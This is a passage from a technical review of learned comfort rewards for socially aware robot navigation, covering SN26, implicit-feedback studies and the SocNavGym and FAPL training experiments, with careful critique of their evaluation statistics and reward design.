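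Much of SN26's average error of 0.160, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from differences between raters. Most test paths have only one rater's score, and a model without information about who is rating cannot predict whether that person is stricter than others. On the control questions, which many people answered and which the team kept out of training, SN26's predictions differed from the average score by only 0.053. If those questions are typical, nearly nine-tenths of the squared error on the test paths comes from individual raters departing from the average. This estimate is uncertain because there are only 15 control questions, and the raters whose answers make up the averages had to pass a test of agreement on those same questions.

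The difference between the two figures matters because a reward has to rank paths correctly. Suppose raters would give one path 0.6 and another 0.7 on average, and the model's errors on the two are independent and follow a bell curve. With a typical error of 0.07, as on the control questions, the model ranks the better path first 83% of the time. With a typical error of 0.21, as measured against single scores, that falls to 63%, not much better than chance. The real figure is probably between these, and closer to 83% if the control questions are representative.

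The test paths came from the same simulators and rooms as the training paths, and the same 22 people scored them. If real paths are spread evenly through the data, only about nine of the 211 test paths involved a real robot. The test therefore shows that SN26 can predict these raters' opinions of similar paths, but it gives no evidence about new raters, a new building, or the unusual movements that a policy might discover in training.

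### A fire and a deadly virus

To test how context affects SN26's scores, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues devised four robot tasks: carrying laboratory samples that contain a deadly virus, searching a restaurant for a fire extinguisher after detecting a fire, keeping track of who is in an office, and delivering fragile objects in a hospital. They then used SN26 to score simulated paths that passed one standing person, one walking person or a group of three, at speeds from 0.2 to 1.6 m/s.

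In the virus scenario, moving at the highest speed or passing close to somebody lowered the robot's score more than in the fire or the office. The fragile delivery gave a similar pattern. In the fire, passing close lowered the score less, and the slowest paths scored near zero even when they gave people more room. Moving slowly lowered the score less in the office than in the fire. These differences make sense, but the team compared the curves only with its own expectations. Nobody collected human scores for the same paths, so the curves may have the right shape and still be wrong about how much closer a robot may pass during a fire.

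As the previous section mentioned, removing the inputs for urgency and preferred speed hardly affected the error. This is weaker evidence against the usefulness of context than it seems. The team removed the ten context numbers in three groups, one group at a time, and the groups overlap in meaning. A language model that rates an errand as urgent will probably also rate it as important and rate comfort as less important, so the remaining groups can provide similar information to the missing one. Retraining without any of the ten numbers would show more clearly whether context helps. The team attributes the small effect to the language model's sometimes inconsistent answers.

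Even with better numbers, a rater's judgement may differ from the experience of someone near the robot. The rater has read that there is a fire, but a diner in the restaurant may know only that a robot has just shot past the table. Raters who excuse the robot are judging whether its behaviour was justified, and the diner may still be frightened. The robot may well be right to hurry, but a designer who uses such a score as the reward should not describe it as a measure of the diner's comfort.

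Some researchers hope that a general-purpose model could judge paths without learning from raters' scores. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) describes a test in which 54 participants looked at images with three or four possible paths drawn on them and picked the one closest to how they would walk. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, did the same task twelve times per image. Its top two choices matched the most popular human choices in the majority of images. But two random picks would include the single most popular path between half and two-thirds of the time, so a bare majority would not show that the model did better than chance. The participants were also describing their own walking, and people may want something different from a robot.

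### Real robots, seen from above

About 96% of the paths collected for SN26 are simulated, which leaves open whether the same features matter when the robot is real. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) drove a wheeled robot among people in a laboratory in Turin, at up to 0.6 m/s, while cameras tracked everybody's position. They tested eight situations, including overtaking, a blind corner and a curious person who kept getting in the way, with three runs of each. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France, who had not been in the room with the robot, then scored overhead animations of the 24 runs.

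Observers gave each run up to four scores out of 5, for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people. The team compared these scores with eleven measured quantities. Five were most closely related to the scores: the smallest distance to a person, the share of time the robot spent in people's intimate zone, the share it spent in the more distant social zone, the time it took to reach the goal, and its average speed. The distance measures were related to unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight, while speed was related only to foresight. Smoothness was the hardest to capture. It was related only to the time to the goal, and not to total turning, which seems the obvious measure.

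Total turning did not help predict raters' scores in the SN26 data either, and the scores again depended on how close the robot came to people. Two sets of raters, one watching mostly simulated robots and the other watching real ones, thus responded to some of the same things. This favors handcrafted rewards, which can easily include distance. A learned model may help more with smoothness, which raters can score but the usual formulas miss.

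*Metrics vs Surveys* also tested whether measurements could sort the runs into the same two groups as the raters' scores. On a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no better than chance, all eleven quantities together scored −0.04. The best selection of five scored 0.54, but the team tried all 2,047 possible selections on the same 24 runs, so the best result will look good partly by luck. That selection includes social work, a measure based on a standard formula for how strongly pedestrians push each other off course. On its own, social work had not reliably tracked any of the four answers. Trepella and colleagues recommend their selections for preliminary screening and still regard surveys as the final test.

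They argue that animations focus raters' attention on speed and distance, which reveal most about a robot's social behaviour, but concede that an animation leaves out the experience of sharing a space with the robot. Someone watching from above can see a robot coming up behind a pedestrian several seconds before the pedestrian notices it, so the viewer will not be startled. In the passing experiments by Neggers and colleagues, people on foot were least comfortable when the robot overtook them. A model trained on ratings of views from above may therefore penalize overtaking too little. Francis and colleagues call reports from people who experience the robot directly the gold standard, and none of the scores behind SNGNN or SN26 are reports of this kind.

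In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) ran the same type of robot 320 times with eight different controllers. The 30 people who had walked around it scored the runs without knowing which controller was in use. The tracked paths, the answers and the weights of SN26 are all public, so anyone could now score these runs with SN26 and test directly how well it predicts the opinions of people who were there. The laboratory measured 4 by 5 m, smaller than any area in the SN26 data. Accurate predictions would therefore be impressive, but poor ones would not show whether the viewpoint or the room caused the errors.

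### From predicting scores to steering a robot

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues did not include policy training in their paper, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have published a policy trained on SN26. How useful SN26 is as a reward is therefore unknown, regardless of how well it predicts scores.

The nearest thing to a test on a real robot is *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2026), which connected a different model to a service robot patrolling corridors. The model had been trained on competence ratings from participants in virtual reality, whom a simulated robot guided through a warehouse. From eight seconds of movement, including changes in the robot's heading and its distance from its goal, the model estimates the probability that a person would call the robot competent. The robot's ordinary navigation program set its velocity unless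 the predicted competence of its next movement fell too low, in which case the model supplied a different velocity.

The robot then did better at corners and around obstacles, and about the same on simple stretches, where the ordinary program was already close to the best possible. The model's predictions for recorded movements also agreed with the team's own annotations (kappa 0.88). So a model built from ratings of a simulated robot can improve the driving of a real one without retraining. But the test scenes contained no people, and Liang and colleagues had removed the person-robot distance from the model's inputs. They judged the improvement by path measurements and the model's own predictions, so a person in the corridor might not have noticed a difference.

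## Studies of people walking with a robot: inferring satisfaction from behaviour

A person who has just walked with a robot can report how it felt, which nobody watching a recording can do. But a questionnaire at the end gives only one answer about several minutes of movement, and questions along the way interrupt the walk and soon tire people. Researchers have therefore turned to inferring people's opinions from their movement, gaze or facial expressions, which are called implicit feedback.

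In *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction* (2008), Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues had a robot read small body signals from a person and use reinforcement learning to adjust its distance, its speed and timing, and how much it met the person's gaze. In a pilot study with twelve people, the robot adapted to individual preferences. Such signals are harder to interpret on a walk through a crowd, because people also slow down, look away and frown for reasons unrelated to the robot.

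### Following a robot that makes mistakes

Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues collected the main dataset on this question, SEAN Together, for *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (2023). The journal version followed in 2025 as *Predicting Human Perceptions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*. Sixty people, mostly university students, wore virtual reality headsets and followed a simulated robot through a warehouse with other pedestrians. A red cross on the floor marked the destination, which the participants did not know in advance. The robot drove properly for 40 seconds, then either spun on the spot or headed the wrong way for 20 seconds, then drove properly again.

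The simulator paused four seconds before each change of behaviour and eight seconds after it. During each pause, participants rated the robot from 1 to 5 on how competent it was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. Using a simulator let the team pause this often without spoiling a real walk, and let the robot drive badly without risking injury. The team collected nearly 3,000 sets of ratings, each paired with a recording of the eight seconds before it. The recordings include the positions of the robot, the follower and nearby pedestrians, the robot's goal, a map of obstacles, the follower's gaze and 73 measurements of the follower's eyes and mouth.

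The three ratings were strongly correlated, and a single underlying factor explained 77% of their variation, so they mostly reflect one opinion about whether the robot was doing its job. Nobody rated comfort, and the robot's deliberate faults were errors in direction rather than in how it behaved around people. The people who gave the ratings were those the robot was guiding, and the bystanders were simulated. A model trained on these ratings might replace the arrival term of a handcrafted reward, but there is less reason to expect it to replace the penalty for coming too close.

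### Positions and faces

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the ratings are to predict by having 100 people guess them for 120 of the recordings, with a small bonus for each correct guess. Some recordings came with an animated face that reproduced the follower's expressions, some with a plan view of everyone's movements and the robot's goal, and some with both. The team then tested several kinds of model on the same task. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, generally did best. The table gives the average error for competence, in points on the five-point scale.

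| Information available | People guessing | Random forest | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Positions, goal and surroundings | 1.03 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.81 |

People who saw only the face did no better than random guessing. The random forest did somewhat better, so the measurements contain some information, but the animated face may have lost the subtler expressions. Adding the face to the positions made the random forest's predictions slightly better for competence and slightly worse for surprise.

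Models were more accurate than people in most comparisons. With all the information, the random forest predicted the exact competence rating 52% of the time, compared with 42% for people. For clarity of intent, however, people with all the information had a slightly smaller average error than any model. The models' advantage was greatest when the robot kept to one pattern with small deviations, such as a detour around an obstacle. People often did better than the models when the robot switched behaviour within the eight seconds or when pedestrians got in its way.

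Zhang and colleagues recommend working on tracking people's bodies before trying to read their faces. That would suit training in simulation, since simulated pedestrians have positions but usually no facial expressions. However, the predictions may depend little on the follower's reaction. The inputs include the robot's position relative to its goal, which can reveal a spin or a wrong turn without any data on the follower. A model that has learned to give low scores to robots heading away from their goals is scoring the robot's conduct, as SN26 does, although its training ratings come from people who were in the encounter.

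A simple test would be to train one model only on the robot's movement and another only on the follower's. The distinction matters because only a model that used people's reactions could learn that something was wrong if, for example, the robot's motor made an alarming noise.

### New users and a real building

A robot in a public place mostly meets people it has no data on, so the team also tested its models on each participant after training them on the other 59, and reported the F1 score. This score combines precision and recall. For a category such as "low", precision is the share of moments labelled low that were low, and recall is the share of low moments that the model found. If a model labels 50 moments low, is right about 30 of them and misses another 10 that were low, its precision is 0.6 (30 of 50) and its recall is 0.75 (30 of 40). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,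 0.67.

On the five-point scale, the average F1 score for unseen users was 0.25. With only two categories, low (a competence rating of 1 or 2, for example) and not low, it was 0.62. Part of this increase comes from having fewer categories. If a program guesses each category as often as it occurs, its precision and recall for a category both equal that category's share of the data, so its F1 score averaged over the categories is about 0.2 with five categories and 0.5 with two. The random answers in the study did score about 0.2 on the five-point scale. If the team averaged the two-category scores in the same way, its models' margin over guessing rose only from 0.05 to 0.12.

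The team then took a real robot to an underground walkway and an entrance corridor at Yale University and asked passers-by to follow it. Forty-five agreed. The robot made the same deliberate mistakes and paused for questions, and the answers gave 235 examples. Faces were often out of the cameras' view, so the models used only positions and movement. A random forest trained on the virtual reality data had two-category F1 scores of 0.55 to 0.58 for the three ratings, and one trained on data from the other passers-by had scores of 0.58 to 0.61.

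The similarity of these results suggests that virtual reality can substitute for some real data. But the scores varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.41. Each person supplied only about five examples, so one wrong prediction could change that person's score a lot, and the spread may have little to do with real differences between people. The team doesn't report what score guessing would get on the campus data, so it is hard to tell how much either model had learned.

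Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, studied people who only had to get past a robot, unlike these passers-by, who had agreed to be guided. Thirty-two volunteers each walked towards a robot five times in a corridor 3.2 m wide and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. An operator steered the robot by remote control, but the volunteers believed it was driving itself. Comfort averaged 4.04 when the robot drove at 1.4 m/s and 3.56 at 2.8 m/s. The measurement most closely related to comfort was the minimum projected time to collision, which depends on speed as well as distance.

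The team combined six measurements into a predictor of whether a person would be comfortable, meaning a rating of 4 or 5, and proposed rewarding robots for paths that the predictor labels comfortable. Its F1 score is 0.72. A predictor that always answered "comfortable" would score 0.79 and be right almost exactly as often, because people were comfortable in 95 of the 145 encounters used, so the 0.72 does not show an improvement on the campus results. The team acknowledges that it chose the weights and thresholds by looking at the same encounters, so the predictor would probably do worse on new people.

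Its labels are somewhat informative, since people were comfortable in 78% of the encounters it labelled comfortable and in 49% of the others. But a robot trained with it as a reward would have been rewarded for 18 of the 50 encounters in which people were uncomfortable.

### What such errors would do to a reward

Zhang and colleagues propose using the two-category prediction as an instantaneous reward, so that a robot could adjust its behaviour as soon as the model detects that it is doing badly. They did not train a robot this way. Suppose the reward is +1 when the model predicts "not low" and −1 when it predicts "low". Suppose also that half of all moments are low and that the model makes both kinds of mistake equally often. An F1 score of 0.62 then means that the model is right 62% of the time, so the average reward is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 for moments that are not low and −0.24 for moments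 that are.

If the errors are random, this reward still favours the right behaviour, but at about a quarter of its intended strength. To balance it against a handcrafted reward of +1 for arriving, a designer would have to multiply it by about four, which would also multiply the noise.

The noise does less harm if the errors cancel out. If the model errs independently at each step, a ten-second walk of 40 good steps gets a higher total than one of 40 bad steps about 98% of the time. But each prediction uses the last eight seconds, and two predictions a quarter of a second apart share 97% of that time, so mistakes will tend to persist. If each walk gets a single prediction that is right or wrong throughout, the good walk scores higher only 38% of the time, the two tie 47% of the time, and the bad walk scores higher 14% of the time.

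Training can average out even this noise if it includes enough walks, which are much easier to collect in simulation than with real people. Averaging does not remove errors that recur in the same situation. If the model regularly mistakes a detour around an obstacle for a wrong turn, the policy will learn to avoid detours, however long it trains.

The eight-second window also makes it harder to assign a penalty to the right step. When a robot stops spinning and sets off correctly, the window still contains most of the spin, so the model may penalise the first few good steps. People guessing the robot's competence and clarity of intent also made larger errors just after its behaviour changed.

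As a robot improves, a growing share of the model's low predictions will be false alarms. If only 5% of the robot's steps are bad and the model's error rates stay the same, the model will label 39% of steps low, and only 8% of those labels will be right. Better behaviour will still earn a higher reward on average. The team suggests that the robot could apologise at each low prediction or ask the person to confirm it. Nearly all the apologies would be unwarranted. Asking would catch the false alarms, but the robot would have to ask at 39% of steps, and implicit feedback is supposed to make such questions unnecessary.

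### Searching for behaviour that looks competent

Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, used the same virtual reality data to change what the robot does. Their model is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table that gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its direct causes. Perceived competence has four direct causes, all describing the robot's last eight seconds:

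- its angle to the goal at the start
- the total amount it turned
- the way its heading relative to the goal changed
- the way its distance from the goal changed

A clustering program sorts the changes of heading into 11 typical patterns and the changes of distance into 10. The other two causes are each divided into four ranges. For each combination of patterns and ranges, the table gives the probability that a person will rate the robot's competence at 4 or 5.

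The team drew the arrows by hand because it had too little data to learn them, so calling them causal relies partly on the team's judgement. That judgement is reasonable, since the simulator, not the follower, determined when the robot would spin or go the wrong way. The table is a bigger concern because it has 4 × 4 × 11 × 10 = 1,760 combinations and fewer than 3,000 samples to fill them, so many combinations must be rare or absent.

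The model had an F1 score of 0.78 for competence and 0.75 for clarity of intent on unseen participants. A random forest given all the data, including faces, scored 0.73 and 0.71. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 0.62, because Diehl and colleagues count a rating of 3 as low. Their model has no information about faces, walls or other pedestrians, which again suggests that the ratings depended mainly on whether the robot was making progress.

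When the model predicts a low rating, a search program looks for a small change in behaviour that would make a high rating more than 90% likely. It starts from the current combination and moves one cause at a time to a neighbouring range or pattern, trying combinations one change away before those two changes away. It skips any combination that occurs five times or fewer in the training data, which is a useful safeguard against movements the model has almost no evidence about. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit. For a robot spinning on the spot, the search might return a pattern in which the robot turns to face its goal and drives towards it.

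To test the results, the team recruited new raters online to watch overhead recordings and judge how competent the follower had found the robot. Forty raters saw the original and changed versions of ten scenes that the model had correctly predicted would get a low rating. Their average score rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5, or 83%. The percentage overstates the gain because the scale starts at 1, but 1.63 points out of a possible 4 is still substantial. Another forty raters saw ten scenes for which the model had wrongly predicted a low rating, and their average rose from 2.69 to 3.42, or 27%.

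So a model built from followers' ratings can find movements that new people rate higher, which most comfort models have not been shown to do. However, the original scenes came from a dataset in which the robot was deliberately made to spin and take wrong turns, so almost any robot that headed for its goal would look better. A handcrafted reward for progress should correct the same faults. The study compared the new movements only with the originals, so it doesn't show whether the model improves on such a reward.

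Followers and observers disagreed about the second set of scenes. The followers had rated the robot's competence there at 4 or 5, contrary to the model's predictions. The new raters, who were trying to guess the followers' opinion, gave the original movements only 2.69. Diehl and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can find more cases in which an average user would want the robot to move differently. But the raters could see the goal marked on the screen, while the followers did not know in advance where they were going. A robot that turns away from a visible goal looks lost, but someone walking behind it may assume that it knows the way. If so, the model and the raters made the same mistake, and the 27% gain measures improvement as judged by people watching from above.

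In the changed recordings, the follower's behaviour was also artificial. The team could not know how a person would have responded to the robot's new movements, so it kept the follower's original ones. As a result, the robot sometimes pulled steadily away from the person it was guiding. In one of the 20 scenes, the robot headed for a wall. Diehl and colleagues suggest repeating the test in virtual reality, with followers who can react. That would also show whether the people being guided prefer the new behaviour.

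### Reactions used as rewards

A few studies have used people's reactions as the reward. *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* (2022) describes a robot waiter that learned how to approach and position itself beside a customer. The robot started from a policy trained on crowdsourced judgements, then adapted to each customer. Its reward came from either an estimate of emotion from the customer's face or the customer's spoken replies. The 21 participants found both adaptive versions more enjoyable and sociable than the starting policy or a randomised one, and rated the robot's positioning as more appropriate.

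This is direct evidence that a facial reaction can help a robot decide where to stand. However, a seated customer facing a waiter is easier to read than a pedestrian, and programs that read faces do not transfer well between settings. Gunes and Churamani (2023), in *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, applied models trained on public collections of faces to people doing office-like tasks. The models labelled people who were concentrating as surprised or as having negative feelings. A reward based on such labels could wrongly penalise a robot when a passer-by is concentrating.

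Movement is easier to measure than satisfaction. *Sample-Efficient Training of Robotic Guide Using Human Path Prediction Network* (2020) describes a guide robot whose reward combined a penalty for the time taken with a bonus for the smoothness of the follower's path. In training, a network that predicts how people walk simulated the followers, so the robot could practise on many artificial paths. The designers decided that a smooth path means a comfortable follower, but an anxious person may also walk smoothly.

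Other researchers have tried using brain signals. Electrodes on the scalp can detect an error-related potential, a characteristic response that occurs when a person sees something go wrong. In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019), people watched a robot attempt a navigation task, and their brain responses sped up the early part of its learning. The response is involuntary, so people don't have to stop to give feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) points out that many earlier systems needed calibration for each user, which makes them hard to use widely. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) extends the approach from navigation to a robot arm, where it also sped up learning. In social navigation, the method is limited to training with volunteers, because visitors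 in a hospital corridor will not be wearing electrodes. The signal also depends on people perceiving a mistake, and they may not perceive one when a robot drives too close to someone without hesitating.

Heart and skin sensors might come closer to measuring unease. Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, recorded 17 people sitting in an apartment while one or two four-legged robots walked about. The signals indicated more stress when robots were present, and more when the robots were travelling through than when they were searching the rooms. A model tested on people not in its training data recognised 82.5% of the robot encounters and 70% of the periods without robots. Participants watched a relaxing nature video during the periods without robots, so the model may have partly learned to recognise the video's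 effects. A reward would also have to distinguish kinds of robot behaviour, which the model did less accurately. Given three options, it correctly identified 65% of the encounters with travelling robots and 53% of those with searching ones.

The team suggests that a later version could control a robot, but has not tried it. Walking would complicate this, because exercise also raises the heart rate. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), a humanoid robot guided older people on foot, and the researchers used heart and skin signals only to evaluate it. For comparison, they recorded the participants walking without the robot, and they excluded the parts of each session in which people were turning or answering questions. A reward based on these signals would need a similar correction at every moment of the walk. Otherwise, a policy could lower people's heart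 rates by making them walk more slowly.

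## Training experiments that used people's judgements

A comfort model that predicts opinions well can still make a poor reward, and the only way to find out is to train a policy on it. Three experiments did this for robots that move among people. SocNavGym (2023) replaced the distance penalty of a handcrafted reward with a learned score, FAPL (2022) replaced the whole reward, and HALO (2025) replaced the obstacle penalty and tested the result on a real robot outdoors. SocNavGym and FAPL are early demonstrations that a policy can learn from such a reward, but neither makes clear how much of the improvement came from people's judgements.

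### SNGNN in place of the distance penalty

SocNavGym is a simulator of rooms with furniture, walls and people who walk, stand in groups or use a laptop. Kapoor and colleagues built it partly to test whether a learned comfort model makes robots more considerate than a formula does. They used the second version of SNGNN, the model trained on ratings of short simulated clips, because it was the only model they could find that scores every step. They trained policies on two rewards.

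| During the step | Handcrafted reward | Reward with SNGNN |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hits something | −1 | −1 |
| The robot reaches its goal | +1 | +1 |
| The robot is within 0.6 m of a person | Closeness penalty | Progress + SNGNN penalty |
| Anything else | Progress | Progress + SNGNN penalty |

Progress is the reduction in the robot's distance to its goal, multiplied by a fixed weight. The SNGNN penalty is the model's score minus 1, also multiplied by a weight, so the penalty is zero for a perfect score and grows as the score falls.

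The robot learned with a dueling deep Q-network, which estimates the return from each available action by adding a value for the situation to a bonus or deduction for the action. The robot takes the action with the highest estimate. Each training session lasted 50,000 runs of up to 200 steps in a room measuring 10 m by 10 m. The simplest scenario had one walking person and a plant. The intermediate scenario had seven people: a standing group of three, a walking group of three, and one person who could start or stop using a laptop. In the hardest scenario, the walking group could also break up and re-form during a run. The table gives the results of 100 test runs for each policy.

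| Scenario | Reward | Any collision | Collision with a person | Timeout | Steps within 0.45 m of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | Handcrafted | 9% | 2% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Simplest | SNGNN | 6% | 2% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Middle | Handcrafted | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Middle | SNGNN | 12% | 6% | 8% | 2.7% |
| Hardest | Handcrafted | 13% | 1% | 53% | 0.2% |
| Hardest | SNGNN | 1% | 1% | 4% | 1.1% |

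In the hardest scenario, the SNGNN reward cut collisions from 13% to 1% and timeouts from 53% to 4%. The whole drop in collisions was with furniture and walls, and the robot hit people equally often with both rewards. In the middle scenario, collisions rose from 2% to 12%, and half of that 12% were with people.

The main measure of comfort was SNGNN's own penalty, which only the SNGNN policy had been trained to reduce. In the hardest scenario, the average total penalty per run was 22.4 for the other policy and 5.4 for the SNGNN policy, a difference of 76%. Part of this difference arose because the SNGNN policy's runs were much shorter, leaving less time for penalties to add up. Dividing each total by the average number of steps reduces the difference to about 41%.

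No people judged either robot, and the results on independent measures were mixed. In the two crowded scenarios, the SNGNN policy's average closest distance to a person was greater than that of the policy trained on the handcrafted reward (1.74 m compared with 1.38 m in the hardest), but the SNGNN policy spent a larger share of its steps within 0.45 m of somebody. The second measure slightly favours the handcrafted reward, because a robot can do well on it by standing in an empty corner for much of a run.

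### Progress and waiting under the two formulas

The two formulas treat progress differently, as well as comfort. A robot that moves 0.1 m closer to its goal while 0.5 m from a bystander earns a progress reward under the SNGNN formula but not under the handcrafted one. In a room with seven people, the robot will often pass someone on the way to its goal.

The handcrafted formula may even reward going back and forth. Normally, a robot that moves a metre away from its goal loses the reward it got for advancing a metre. But while it is within 0.6 m of somebody, it is not penalised for the lost ground, and it can be rewarded for the same progress again once it is farther from that person. Whether this increases its total reward depends on how large the closeness penalty is relative to the progress reward. In the middle scenario, the policy trained with the handcrafted reward travelled 10.4 m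 per run on average, compared with 4.6 m for the SNGNN policy, and ran out of time in half its runs. Going back and forth could explain this, but there could be other causes.

The two formulas also treat waiting differently. Under the handcrafted formula, a robot standing well away from people gets a reward of zero at every step. Under the SNGNN formula, it gets a small penalty at every step that scores below 1, which encourages it to finish. In the hardest scenario, the policy trained with the handcrafted formula stood still for an average of 81 steps per run, compared with less than one for the policy trained with the SNGNN formula.

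The drop in timeouts could therefore come entirely from these two differences and not from the raters' opinions. A fairer comparison would use a handcrafted reward that gives credit for progress everywhere, subtracts a small amount for every step and keeps the 0.6 m penalty. Kapoor and colleagues mapped the SNGNN penalty around people and found that it is roughly circular, like the handcrafted penalty, but falls off along a curve instead of a straight line. If the curve accounts for most of the difference, a designer could specify it by hand.

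The team also reports only one trained policy for each reward in each scenario. Two training runs with the same reward can produce quite different policies, because they start from different random networks and include different situations. The rise from 2 to 12 collisions in 100 test runs is unlikely to be due to chance in testing, but both it and the improvement in the hardest scenario could be due to chance in training. Repeating each training run five or ten times would settle this, and could be done quickly because the simulator is fast.

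### A reward learned entirely from comparisons

SocNavGym's designers still set the reward values for collisions, arrival and progress themselves. The year before, Wang and colleagues had derived the whole reward from pairwise comparisons, using a method called feedback-efficient active preference learning (FAPL). The robot therefore had to learn from the raters' choices both how to reach its goal and how to treat people on the way.

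An untrained robot moves almost at random, so a rater gains little from watching two clips of it. FAPL therefore begins with exploration. For 3,000 runs, the robot gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which increases with the distance between the new state and the most similar ones in its recent experience. This produces varied behaviour, including plenty of bad behaviour, but very few examples of good manners, so the authors added some by steering the simulated robot with a keyboard for 500 runs.

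The demonstrations are stored with the robot's own experience, without rewards. Raters compare clips of them with other clips, so they can rate a clumsy demonstration below another clip. This is a sensible precaution because it is hard to steer a robot smoothly through a crowd with four keys.

Ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, then made 1,500 comparisons. Each clip was 35 steps long, or about 15 seconds, so the comparisons covered about 12.5 hours of footage. The program chose pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain, because comparisons the model can already predict add little to its training.

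FAPL trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate the return that will follow. The policy also gets a bonus for varying its choices, so that it doesn't settle too early on one way of moving. The algorithm can learn from stored experience, including experience from an earlier policy or a person at a keyboard, which greatly reduces the simulation needed. But while the reward model is still changing, the stored rewards come from older and worse versions of it, so FAPL recalculates them after each update.

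The simulated robot could see only 90 degrees ahead, as if it had a single camera. The team tested each policy in 500 new situations with 5, 10 and 15 pedestrians, and measured the share of time the robot spent within 0.3 m of somebody. SARL, the method from *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, did best on this measure among the policies with a handcrafted reward.

| Method | Too close, 5 / 10 / 15 people | Seconds to goal, 5 / 10 / 15 people |
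|---|---|---|
| SARL, handcrafted reward | 13.7% / 17.2% / 25.1% | 27.3 / 32.5 / 38.7 |
| Comparisons only | 2.9% / 4.3% / 6.1% | 24.2 / 28.7 / 31.9 |
| Full FAPL | 1.8% / 2.5% / 4.8% | 25.3 / 30.1 / 34.1 |

The second and third rows differ only in the exploration and demonstrations. With ten pedestrians, adding these cut the time the robot spent too close to people from 4.3% to 2.5%, but the robot took 1.4 seconds longer to arrive. Each version had its own 1,500 comparisons, so the improvement didn't come from more feedback.

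The comparison with SARL is much harder to interpret. SARL's handcrafted reward penalises gaps under 0.2 m, while the test counts gaps under 0.3 m. FAPL's raters had no fixed threshold and could prefer a robot that kept farther away. Some of the difference between 17.2% and 2.5% must therefore come from the designer's choice of threshold, which is easy to change.

SARL also had less information than it was designed to use, since the FAPL tests restricted the view to 90 degrees and treated people's speed and size as unknown. Its learning algorithm and networks differed from FAPL's too. A more informative baseline would have used soft actor-critic training with the same exploration and demonstrations as FAPL, but a handcrafted reward with a penalty that starts at 0.3 m or more.

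Still, unlike SocNavGym, FAPL improved on a measure that nobody trained its policy to improve. The policy spent less time within 0.3 m of a person. Ten raters conveyed a preference for more room without a written rule about distance.

### Pedestrians who ignore the robot

The simulated people in FAPL avoided each other but did not react to the robot. Wang and colleagues chose this setting so that the robot would not learn to make everyone else yield. A reward based only on collisions and close passes may never correct that behaviour, because people move out of the way before either occurs.

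The setting came from *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, in which Chen and colleagues tested SARL with a "visible" robot, which people reacted to, and an "invisible" one, which they did not. They valued the invisible setting as a clean test of whether the robot understood the crowd, since its movements could not change what people did, but considered the visible setting more realistic. The choice of setting also affects which methods perform well. FAPL was compared with ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance formula designed for situations where each side does half of the avoiding. ORCA performed badly, as the FAPL team had predicted, because the people were not avoiding the robot.

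The setting also limits a reward learned from comparisons, because raters who watch such clips never see a pedestrian hesitate, speed up or swerve in response to the robot. They can judge how close the robot came and whether its path looked sensible, but not whether it forced someone to change course, which is one of the clearest signs of bad manners on a real pavement.

Researchers still train robots in simulations where people cannot see the robot. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* calls this "ghost mode" and switches it off for testing, so that simulated people react to the finished policy. It sets the penalty at 50 for what it calls an active collision with a person and at 3.5 for a passive one. A collision is presumably passive when the person walks into the robot, which will happen often if people cannot see it. After training in ghost mode, researchers could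 simply show raters clips in which the simulated people can see the robot, which would add people's reactions to the comparisons.

### Ten people and a robot that had to stop

Wang and colleagues also collected ratings from people who had shared a space with the robot, which neither of the other two experiments did. Ten participants (eight men; average age 22) walked between assigned points in an open area of about 23 by 16 m while a physical robot crossed it. Each of two groups was tested with three policies (SARL, the version with comparisons only, and full FAPL) in three arrangements of starting points and goals, for a total of 18 tests. The order was random, and nobody knew which policy controlled the robot. After each test, the participants rated the robot's comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5.

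The team split people by whether they had been within 0.6 m of the robot for more than two seconds. Those who had been that close rated FAPL highest for both comfort and naturalness. The others gave all three policies similar, middling scores for comfort, which the team attributes to too little contact to judge. The results appear only in a chart, without a statistical test, and a test on ten people in two groups would not have been very precise.

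Separating people by how close they were to the robot makes sense, but it can bias a comparison of two policies, because who ends up close depends on the robot's behaviour as well as the person's. If one policy drives the robot up to people who are busy with something else, while the other brings it close mostly to people who choose to approach it, the "close" ratings of the two policies may come from different kinds of encounter.

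A bigger problem is that, to protect the hardware, the team made the robot stop whenever its policy output a turn of more than 90 degrees. Participants complained about these stops in the interviews. One said that SARL's robot "always stopped immediately" and that the version without demonstrations sometimes did too, which was annoying and made the participant a little nervous. The stops were also loud enough to attract the attention of people farther away.

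Commanding many sharp turns is a real fault in a policy, and one the team expected handcrafted rewards to produce. But the participants were reacting to emergency stops, which none of the policies had commanded. If the robot had been able to make the turns, people might have found them more or less unpleasant than the stops. Counting the forced stops for each policy would show how much of the difference in ratings they could explain.

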